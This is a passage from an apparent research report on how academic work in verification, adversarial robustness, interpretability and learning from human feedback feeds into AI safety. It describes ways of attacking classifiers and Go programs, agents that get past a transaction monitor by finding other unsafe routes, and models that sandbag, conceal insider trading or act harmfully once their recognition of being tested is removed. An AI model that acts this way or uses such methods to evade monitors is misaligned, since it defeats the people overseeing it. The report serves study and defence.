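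Even an accurate specification of each action may not make a whole task safe. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents carrying out transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The finding rests on a single study, and Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest rating for certainty. Still, it is a reason for caution about the reply that narrow properties are enough, since an agent can cause harm through actions that nobody thought to forbid.

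### The AI and the software around it

These results affect two kinds of guarantee differently. One covers an AI system's own behaviour, such as how a neural network controls a power grid or whether a chatbot manipulates people. The other covers the software around it, such as the kernel that isolates it from other programs or the code that serves its answers.

The case that this research contributes to AI safety is much stronger for the software around an AI than for the AI itself. People can usually say what a kernel should do, and with seL4 they have proved that a real one does it. Ammann reports that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attack in HACMS, a US military research programme that tested them on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Proofs about an AI's own behaviour so far cover small networks and narrow properties, and the specification objection still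 applies to the properties that matter most.

Proofs about the surrounding software may also last longer as AI improves. If a kernel never lets one program read another's memory without permission, that remains true however capable the program is. In Leech's terms, a large fraction of this work could carry over to very advanced systems, even if the fraction for network verification is small. An AI might still get around the protection by persuading an employee to give it access, misusing permissions it already has, or exploiting hardware behaviour that the proof's assumptions left out.

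It is less clear how much this contributes to AI safety today. Keystone has only just begun, and a proof that could help contain an advanced AI contributes little until developers use the software it covers. Still, seL4's developers were trying to build a secure kernel, and ARIA now treats their work as evidence that its own programme's plans are possible. seL4 is therefore a good example of unlabelled work influencing explicit safety research, although it has so far influenced what researchers attempt rather than how anyone runs an advanced model.

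## Robustness to unusual and hostile inputs

Most robustness research tries only to make failures rarer and harder to find. Because it doesn't aim for proof, it can work with larger networks than verification can. Deliberate attacks were the most common safety topic at the main conferences from 2020 to 2022. Much of the work on them focused on image classifiers, so its value for very capable AI depends on what carries over to other systems.

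### How to fool a classifier

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that tiny changes to an image can make a good classifier mislabel it. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make the classifier give a chosen wrong label. An exact answer was too hard to compute, so they used an approximate search. In one test, AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of altered photographs as ostriches. The typical change to a pixel was less than 2 brightness levels out of 255. They called such images adversarial examples and could make one from every image they tried.

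Random changes do much less damage than adversarial ones. A model still classified half of a set of handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them hardly readable to people, but it got none right after adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large.

A simplified classifier shows why small changes chosen by an attacker can have much more effect than random ones. Suppose its score is the sum of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, each multiplied by 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker moves every number by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by only about 0.02. Real networks are more complicated but often respond to small changes in a similar way.

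Adversarial examples also transfer between networks. Images altered to fool one digit classifier fooled a second classifier with a different design 20% of the time, while slightly stronger random noise never did. An attacker who can't see inside a system may therefore be able to develop an attack using a substitute.

Seven researchers at Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal did this work, so industry was involved in the field from the start.

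### Training against attacks

The obvious remedy is to train the network on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, all at MIT, expressed this as a contest between an attacker and a trainer:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for a change from the allowed set S. The loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is, and E is the average over all images. The attacker maximises the loss by finding, for each image, the allowed change that makes the answer as wrong as possible. The trainer chooses the parameters that minimise the average of this worst-case loss.

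Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The gradient shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the loss. The attack moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls back any that have gone past the limit, and repeats. When they restarted the attack from many random points, it kept reaching similar losses. They took this as evidence that other attacks using the gradient wouldn't do much better, though it isn't a proof.

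They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, and allowed changes of up to 8 levels. With ordinary training, their network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. With adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step attack. The same network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, so readers need to know how strong an attack was to interpret a robustness score.

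### Defences that failed when re-tested

Researchers proposed many other defences, and many did well in their inventors' own tests. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences published at ICLR 2018 that were meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. They found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, and they broke six of those completely and the other partly.

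A defence might round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network. A very slight change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the standard attack can't use it to choose a direction. But the harmful images still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, then check whether the resulting image gets past the defence. If a defence makes random changes instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many of them.

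These tests, each designed around a particular defence, are called adaptive evaluations, and they are hard to do well. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke many newer defences whose inventors had tried to test them adaptively. Researchers now test the safeguards on language models to the same standard.

### Progress on a standard benchmark

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It lowers a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack. The table shows CIFAR-10 results from an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels.

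| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry dated 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry overall, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robustness has improved slowly. The best model, which had 300 million extra synthetic images to learn from, still fails on more than a quarter of the images under changes that people would hardly notice. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best model on RobustBench in April 2026 scored 42.66% under attack and 75.22% on ordinary images.

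Adversarial training has held up well when re-tested. The 44.04% in the table is close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues first reported, though it is for a somewhat different network. By contrast, four other published defences on the leaderboard score below 1.5%. Another scored 18.5% on the standard attacks, but only 7.4% when testers tried harder.

Stronger attacks can take a few points off even good defences. The model MeanSparse scored 75.28% on the standard attacks, which would put it first on the leaderboard, but a stronger attack cut this to 73.10%. A September 2026 preprint, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, claims 76.63% for a defence that uses randomness. That figure isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard because it comes from the paper's own tests, which followed a different protocol. Defences of this kind have also often done worse once other people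 attacked them.

The table also understates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because its undefended model is far less accurate than the best available. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images right, while the ten most robust models average 93.65%, so they make about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the figures are 91% and 77.94%. Part of the gap comes from differences in network design. The robust models as a whole were still less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A company that expects few attacks may not want to accept that loss of accuracy.

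### Randomised smoothing

If a defence is proven to work, confidence in it doesn't depend on how hard testers tried to break it. The exact verifiers described earlier provide such proofs, but they don't scale well to large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided this problem by building a new classifier from the original one. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original network on them, and returns the most common label.

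Suppose σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common answer, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. The new classifier's answer can't change as long as the image moves by less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

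R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The proof works because the noise spreads each image into a cloud of nearby images. If an attacker moves the image a short way, the new cloud still overlaps heavily with the old one, so the network's answers can't change much. Cohen and colleagues calculated the worst case for any network. In this example, if the attacker moves the image by 0.3, at least 75% of the noisy copies still get the original answer. At 0.64, that minimum falls to 50%, so the second most common answer could tie with the original.

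The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.64 could change one number in the image by 163 levels out of 255, or a thousand numbers by about 5 levels each. If the attacker changed every number in a full-size ImageNet photograph equally, each would change by less than half a level.

Within that distance, the guarantee covers every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented. But it only ensures that the answer stays the same, so a classifier could be certified to keep mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The guarantee applies to the new classifier, not to the original network, and it doesn't extend to larger changes, such as turning the sign round or covering half of it.

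The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the tester estimates pA and pB from samples. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the tester can only be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993. That limits R to about 1.2 when σ is 0.5. More samples would allow a larger radius, but each one requires another run of the network.

The method's main advantage is that it works with a network of any size or design. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier got 67% of unaltered images right, and for 49% of images it was both correct and provably stable within a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3, with more noise, it got 44% of unaltered images right and was correct and provably stable for 12%. Researchers have since extended smoothing to other kinds of change, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes a series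 of negative results about the method.

### Are tiny pixel changes a realistic threat?

Justin Gilmer and colleagues, mostly at Google, questioned the purpose of much of this research in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They argued that real attackers rarely have to keep their changes too small to see. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign down or cover it. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, add a border or choose a different picture, and keep trying until one gets through. A defence against tiny changes may do nothing to stop these attacks. They wanted researchers either to describe a realistic attacker or to present small changes as an abstract problem, without claiming a security benefit.

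Hendrycks listed a similar criticism in a post he co-wrote on safety research, which was that most of the field studies particular changes to images and neglects large distortions and unforeseen attacks. The post also conceded that little knowledge seemed to pass between research on images and on text.

One reply is that small changes are only a starting point. Mądry and colleagues had already called for definitions closer to what people see as similar. RobustBench's maintainers point to other benefits, including networks that are easier to interpret and better resistance to some kinds of change not used in training. These are good reasons to study the subject, but they don't show that the defences would stop a real attacker.

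Hendrycks's post gives a reason more closely tied to advanced AI. Suppose one AI system learns to score how well a plan fits human values, and another searches for plans with high scores. Even without hostile intent, the second system may find bad plans that the first scores highly, much as an attacker finds images that fool a classifier. In this view, attacks on images are a useful test case because the gradient makes them unusually powerful, and future AI systems may be equally good at finding weaknesses in text or plans.

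This is a good argument for studying powerful attacks, but it doesn't fully answer Gilmer and colleagues. A realistic attacker can usually make both small and large changes, so a system that fails against small changes is unsafe against that attacker, but one that withstands them may still be unsafe. The benchmarks are more useful for ruling out defences than for showing which ones will work in practice.

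### Beating superhuman Go programs

Researchers can test robustness in the board game Go without an artificial limit on pixel changes, because the attacker can make any legal move. Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first published in 2022. Some Go players objected that an early version of the adversary won through a technicality in the scoring rules. A later version won by capturing stones, and beat KataGo in more than 97% of games at settings where KataGo is much stronger than any human.

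Amateurs could beat the adversary at Go, but it exploited a particular weakness in KataGo. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned to use this attack without a computer's help. A program can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that a person would easily avoid.

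A 2024 follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training KataGo on positions that people had constructed to illustrate the attack, training it over repeated rounds against new adversaries, and replacing its network with one of a different design, a vision transformer. Some of these stopped the old attack, but new adversaries trained against the defended programs won 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively. Most of the successful attacks were again variations on the ring. Testing with only the original attack would have made the defences look stronger than they were, as happened with the image classifiers.

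The result is worrying partly because Go should be an easy case to defend. The rules never change, the program can play millions of practice games, and the defenders knew roughly what the attack looked like. But real attackers may not be able to practise against a system as freely as these adversaries did, so the win rates don't predict how often other AI systems would fail.

Both teams included people from the safety non-profit FAR AI and from universities including MIT, and the first also included researchers at Berkeley. Leech's rule would credit much of this work to the explicit safety community, even though the idea of searching for adversarial inputs came from researchers in an adjacent field.

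### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some inputs are unusual without being hostile. A classifier trained only on chest scans may give a confident diagnosis for a knee scan. An anomaly detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, and passes high-scoring cases to a person or switches the system to a cautious default. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that such detectors could also help reveal misuse or unexpected behaviour in advanced AI. But if 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will raise about 53 false alarms for every real one, and its operators may start to ignore it. Hendrycks's post says that progress on anomaly detection has been even slower than on adversarial robustness. It also raises the objection that a warning about a dangerous AI is of little use if nobody can then stop the system.

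### Defences and tests

The case that these defences directly help with very capable AI is weak. They reduce accuracy, they mostly protect image classifiers against small changes, and the best ones still fail often. Critch rated the related field of out-of-distribution robustness only 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, while Hendrycks's post gives adversarial robustness its top rating for importance. Much of that disagreement is about whether the problem matters, and the problem can be very important even if current defences don't work for very capable AI.

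The lessons about testing carry over much better, because they don't depend on images. If a safeguard has been tested only against attacks designed for other systems, its developers know little about how well it will withstand an attacker who studies it. The Go experiments show this in a very different setting. But better testing can only show that a safeguard is inadequate, and developers still have to find a better one or decide not to rely on it.

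This affects how to score the field in Leech's formula. RobustBench's maintainers counted more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness around 2020, and most proposed attacks or defences for particular settings. A fairly small number established how to test a defence properly. A low relevance share may therefore be right for the typical robustness paper, but multiplying it by the number of researchers would undervalue those few results.

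## Interpretability inside and outside the safety community

Interpretability has more safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences than any other topic, and two groups of researchers work on it. One is mostly in universities, where people have long studied explanation, probing and causality in neural networks. The other calls its work mechanistic interpretability and developed around AI companies and safety funders. For several years the two groups published in different places and often didn't read each other's work, although they used many of the same methods.

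### Two histories

Researchers were looking inside neural networks well before modern AI. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman tracked how a small network's internal activity changed as it read a sentence word by word (cited in Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Other researchers in the 1990s translated small networks into finite-state machines, which move between a fixed number of states by explicit rules. Barez and colleagues liken that work to today's attempts to extract algorithms from language models.

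*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) covers the more recent history. By 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, were publishing studies of how networks represent grammar. They held the first workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. In 2020, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave interpretability its own track at its main conference.

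Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and used it in a series of posts on image classifiers that OpenAI researchers published from March 2020 to April 2021. At the time, people usually explained an image classifier with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect its answer. Olah wanted a name for the more ambitious goal of working out from a network's weights what algorithm it had learned.

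Some of these researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. There they described induction heads, which are attention heads that work together to continue a repeated pattern. If a model has read "ABABA", one head helps find an earlier "A" and another picks out the "B" that followed it, so the model predicts "B" again. NLP researchers had already described what individual heads did, but explaining how two of them combine was an advance.

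Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the mechanistic approach was new in computer vision but continued an existing field in natural language processing (NLP). Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They joined because they thought understanding AI might reduce existential risk. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some safety researchers opposed publication because it might help people build dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers therefore didn't know this community existed.

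Saphra and Wiegreffe found that the term "mechanistic interpretability" is now used in four ways. In the strictest sense, a study is mechanistic only if it identifies a cause inside the model. Some people use the term for any study of a model's internals, others for all research on interpreting AI, and others for work by members of one community. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, suggested that mechanistic interpretability differed from other interpretability mainly in the authors' social network. A count of papers with this label therefore partly reflects social ties between researchers.

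### The complaint about rediscovery

When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences in 2023, NLP researchers complained that they were reinventing existing methods. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion wrote that one paper ignored about five years of work on its topic, including direct precedents and better baselines.

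According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers mainly replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Some of their defenders added that academic researchers often judged an explanation by whether users found it helpful, which doesn't show that it is true. They also argued that reverse-engineering a network is slow and rarely produces the benchmark scores reviewers like. Others pointed out that critics had mostly named older papers with a similar general idea, not papers with the same experiments and conclusions.

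The discovery of induction heads supports this reply, because the newcomers found something earlier researchers had missed. But even a new result can suffer if its authors don't know the mistakes others have already made with the same method. Saphra and Wiegreffe are on the NLP side of the dispute, though they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

### Linear probes, from Montreal to Gemini

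Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, wanted to know what each layer of a network contributes. They worked at Mila, the Montreal institute. For each layer, they took the list of numbers h that the layer produces for an image and trained a very simple classifier on it:

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

W and b are numbers that the probe learns, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training the probe doesn't change the network. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once.

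On ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, a probe on the raw image chose the wrong label 99% of the time. The error fell at almost every layer Alain and Bengio tested, to 31% at the last. A layer can't add information about the image, but it can make the existing information easier to use. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion and the computer file that encodes it. The file contains at least as much information, but a person could recognise the danger quickly only from the photograph.

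They suggested using probes to understand networks and diagnose faulty ones, but did not mention catastrophic risk, so their paper is unlabelled work under this report's definitions. The method also had other origins, since Barez and colleagues cite similar studies of language from 2015.

NLP researchers used probes to test whether a model's internal activity revealed a word's part of speech or the structure of a sentence. They also found that probes can mislead. In some badly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more from random numbers than from a trained model. One remedy, proposed in 2019, was to also train the probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those nearly as well as real grammatical categories, its success is weak evidence about the model. Even a sound probe can't show whether the model uses the information it finds, so researchers also began removing that information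 to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

By 2025, safety researchers were using probes to look for deception. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Apollo Research trained several kinds of probe on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Apollo tested them on cases where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. A simple linear probe was best at telling deceptive answers from unrelated text. The gap in performance between methods was smaller on the more important task of telling deceptive answers from honest ones.

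In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect conversations with serious consequences, such as requests for investment advice. Their best probes performed about as well as language models trained to monitor conversations, and used as little as a millionth of the computing power. McKenzie and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio's paper and a survey of older NLP methods.

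The clearest evidence that interpretability is used in practice comes from Google DeepMind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that use the model's internal activity to detect when a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. The company has put probes of this kind into public versions of Gemini. They need little extra computation because Gemini produces this activity anyway. The best probes were about as accurate as asking another language model to check each request, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

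Kramár and colleagues had to redesign the probes for long prompts. A basic probe scores every token and averages the scores. If ten tokens of a malicious request each score 10 and everything else scores 0, the average is 1 in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.01 in a prompt of 10,000. One of the new designs uses the highest scores instead, so an attacker can't hide a request by adding harmless text. The best results came from passing the most doubtful requests, about 8% of them, to a language model for a second check.

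The new probes still do little to stop attackers who adapt to them, and most image defences failed against such attackers too. The probes also detect dangerous requests from users, which is easier than detecting a model that is hiding its own aims. Still, the history of the method is unusually clear. Kramár and colleagues credit linear probes to Alain and Bengio, and a company now uses the method to keep a very capable system from causing harm.

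### Sparse coding and the disappointment with autoencoders

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University, were trying to explain why some cells in the brain's visual system respond to short edges at particular angles. They looked for a collection of basic patterns, or dictionary, from which a computer could rebuild small patches of natural photographs using only a few patterns at a time. In a common form, the method chooses patterns dᵢ and strengths aᵢ to minimise

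‖x − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

where x is the patch. The first term measures how badly the patterns rebuild it, and the second penalises using too many of them. λ sets the balance between the two. The patterns that Olshausen and Field's program learned looked like the short edges that the brain cells prefer.

The same method can separate concepts that a network has packed together. Suppose a network stores three concepts in two numbers, using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The state (−1, 1.74) could mean that the second concept is present with strength 2. But the three directions add to zero, so strengths of 1, 3 and 1 would produce the same state. The penalty is smaller for the first explanation, whose strengths total 2 instead of 5, so the method chooses it. This is the right choice if few concepts are present at once, as researchers usually assume.

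Several academic groups applied the idea to language. In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues at Princeton used sparse coding to separate the meanings of ambiguous words, and described the vector for such a word as a superposition of its meanings. NLP researchers kept working on sparse representations from 2018 onwards. In 2021, Olshausen co-wrote a paper that applied dictionary learning to transformers.

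Safety researchers partly rediscovered the problem, though the solution was not a rediscovery. Olah's group had noticed that one unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, and in 2020 they too wrote about superposition. Academics had been studying much the same problem since about 2012 under the name "entanglement", but the group barely discussed that work in its early posts. A longer Anthropic paper in 2022 discussed it more fully.

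That solution was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that calculates all the strengths in one step instead of searching for the best ones each time. In 2023, Anthropic and a separate team of independent and non-profit researchers used sparse autoencoders to find recognisable features in language models. Both groups cited earlier research on sparse coding, and Barez and colleagues say the method is "built directly on decades of work" in that field. By mid-2024, researchers could apply the method to models with billions of parameters.

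Sparse autoencoders then did worse than hoped on practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving them lower priority. The team had tested whether their features could help recognise harmful requests, and ordinary linear probes did better, particularly on requests unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders seemed to discard some of the information the probes relied on. Apollo's deception probes had also done best without autoencoder features, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a similar pattern for more elaborate methods that map a model's features.

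In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) overstated the March announcement by writing that DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They cited this as part of their evidence that years of effort had produced little insight. Late in 2025, however, Transformer reported that DeepMind was pulling back from more of its mechanistic work. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called "really simple, really boring".

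The comparison is a little unfair to sparse autoencoders, because they might reveal a concept that nobody expected, whereas a probe can find only what someone has thought to look for and has examples of. That could be valuable if an advanced AI develops aims that its makers haven't imagined. But this advantage is harder to measure, and probes, the older academic method, did better on the tasks that people could measure.

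### Testing causes inside a model

Causal methods began outside computer science too. Statisticians and social scientists use mediation analysis to study how one thing affects another. If a training scheme raises wages, for example, they may ask how much of the rise comes through better qualifications (the indirect effect) and how much in other ways (the direct effect). In 2001, Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave general definitions of both effects.

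Jesse Vig of Salesforce and colleagues, some at Harvard and the Technion, applied mediation analysis to language models in 2020. They studied gender bias with sentences such as "The nurse said that", after which a model tends to predict "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" makes "he" more likely. To find out which parts of the model carry this effect, they left "nurse" in the sentence but gave one component the value it has when the word is "man". If this raises the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.2 to 0.3, that component's indirect effect is 0.3/0.2 − 1, or 50%.

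Safety researchers call this operation activation patching. Nanda's popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability attributed it to a paper from that year about where language models store facts. That paper, by researchers at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion, cited Vig's work, and Belinkov co-wrote both. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford had also used the technique in 2020. Researchers who learned it from the guide would have missed most of its history.

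Geiger and his colleagues later developed causal abstraction, which tests whether a simple algorithm faithfully summarises what a network does. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two before adding the third. The researcher runs it on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the value in the part thought to hold the first sum with the value from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. The theory behind the test came from earlier work on causality by philosophers and computer scientists.

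In 2022, Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, introduced a similar test called causal scrubbing. The first write-up didn't cite the Stanford work. When a reader asked about this, the Redwood researchers replied that they had known the work well, thought their own method was importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it. The Stanford group's next paper seems to have removed several of the differences. A missing citation is therefore only weak evidence that researchers rediscovered an idea.

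### Explanations that ignored the model

The strongest evidence against academic explanation research comes from a test of saliency maps. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues, most of them at Google, replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change completely. Some maps did change, but two popular kinds, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, stayed much the same even when the network had become useless.

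These maps had looked convincing because they outlined the objects in a picture. The outlines came largely from edges in the image, which a program can find without any information about the classifier. A doctor might see a map highlighting a tumour and conclude that the classifier had recognised it, even though the map would have looked almost identical for a classifier that had learned nothing.

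Critics concluded that most explainability research is irrelevant to safety, much like the radiology commenter who dismissed over 90% of it. The sanity checks support part of this view. Many papers had used saliency methods that failed the checks, so counting those papers would overstate the field's contribution. But other saliency methods passed, including maps that show the gradient at each pixel. Saliency is also only one kind of interpretability research, and the results don't directly apply to probes or causal methods, which have their own problems.

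Mechanistic interpretability also draws on academic saliency research. Olah chose the word "mechanistic" partly to distinguish his research from saliency maps, but mechanistic researchers have since adopted gradient-based attribution. For example, they use gradients to estimate quickly which components are worth patching.

### A theory from neuroscience

A result from July 2026 borrows global workspace theory from a more distant science. The theory is an account of conscious access, which is a person's ability to report information and reason with it. It holds that the brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel without awareness, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version based on the brain's anatomy.

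Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something like a global workspace in a language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in the model's internal activity at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. Multiplying a layer's activity by J, then applying the model's usual final step, gives a ranked list of the words that this activity tends to make the model say.

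When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Further tests suggested that the model uses such representations for much of its complex reasoning. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently but struggled with harder problems.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to study safety. During some tests of the model's behaviour, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised it was being tested. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved in harmful ways that it otherwise hadn't. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

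Anthropic says in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the neuroscientists' model "inspired much of our work". In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic in May and June, and say that the company's report changed partly in response to their questions.

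Anthropic mainly took from neuroscience a set of properties to test. The Jacobian lens refines the logit lens, which a pseudonymous writer introduced on a safety forum in 2020. Gurnee and colleagues first looked for representations that the model could put into words, then checked whether these also had the other properties that global workspace theory associates with conscious access, and were surprised to find that they did. This order makes it less likely that they found a workspace only because of how they defined it, although the theory still shaped which experiments they ran.

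The Anthropic researchers don't claim to have found a copy of the brain's workspace. A transformer has no obviously separate specialist processes, and the sharing they observed happens in one pass through the layers instead of through repeated loops. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Their lens works only for concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model. Because the researchers studied their own company's models and the company chose the commentators, independent tests on other models would make the finding much more secure.

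### Which way the ideas travelled

All three methods traced here began in academic research that wasn't about AI safety. Safety researchers then adapted them, tested them on larger models and helped put one of them, probes, to practical use. Most of the important later papers cite the earlier ones. The complaint about rediscovery applies more fairly to the newcomers' guides and early posts, and to their choice of terms, than to the methods safety researchers ended up using.

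Ideas from the safety community have also spread to academia. Researchers there have used the logit lens, and the study of circuits (groups of components that together carry out a task) has influenced NLP. The two groups now often work together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who helped to develop causal abstraction, wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for a meeting organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire.

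On balance, the record supports Leech on the origin of the methods, since the safety community has borrowed more of its basic tools from academia than it has supplied. But tracing today's methods backwards is bound to turn up useful precursors and miss the many academic methods that led to nothing. The three histories therefore show that a few academic papers were very useful to safety researchers, but not what fraction of the field was useful.

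They also don't show that academics would have found the safety uses themselves. Alain and Bengio noted that researchers could use a probe to look for any kind of information in a network, but mostly safety researchers and AI companies later used probes to detect deception and cyberattacks. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a safety non-profit. Under Leech's rule, Bengio's 2016 work on probes would therefore count as academia's contribution, and his current safety research as the explicit community's.

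## Learning from human feedback, and ideas from complexity theory

Like linear probes, two central ideas in alignment research have academic roots. One is training AI systems on people's judgements, which helped turn language models into chat assistants. The other is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Debate draws on the mathematics of how a weak computer can check a strong one.

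### Learning a reward from people

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Someone has to supply the reward function, which scores what the system does. That is easy for a game with points but hard for a robot scrambling an egg, because the function has to work from the robot's sensors, and a crude version may reward the wrong behaviour.

Academics had several ways around this. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, but these need demonstrations, which people can't give for some tasks, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, uses a person's ratings instead. Other researchers asked people which of two attempts was better.

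To learn from such comparisons, a program needs a formula that connects rewards with choices. The usual one is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(a) is the total reward the program predicts for attempt a. If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives each attempt a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward attempt a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts r to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. If r(a) is 1 higher than r(b) but the person picks b, training narrows the gap.

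Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952, and Elo chess ratings work in much the same way. The model treats people's mistakes as random. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for such methods, warns that ignoring systematic bias can lead a program to infer the wrong preferences. If people tend to choose longer answers regardless of quality, r will reward length.

### What the 2017 paper added

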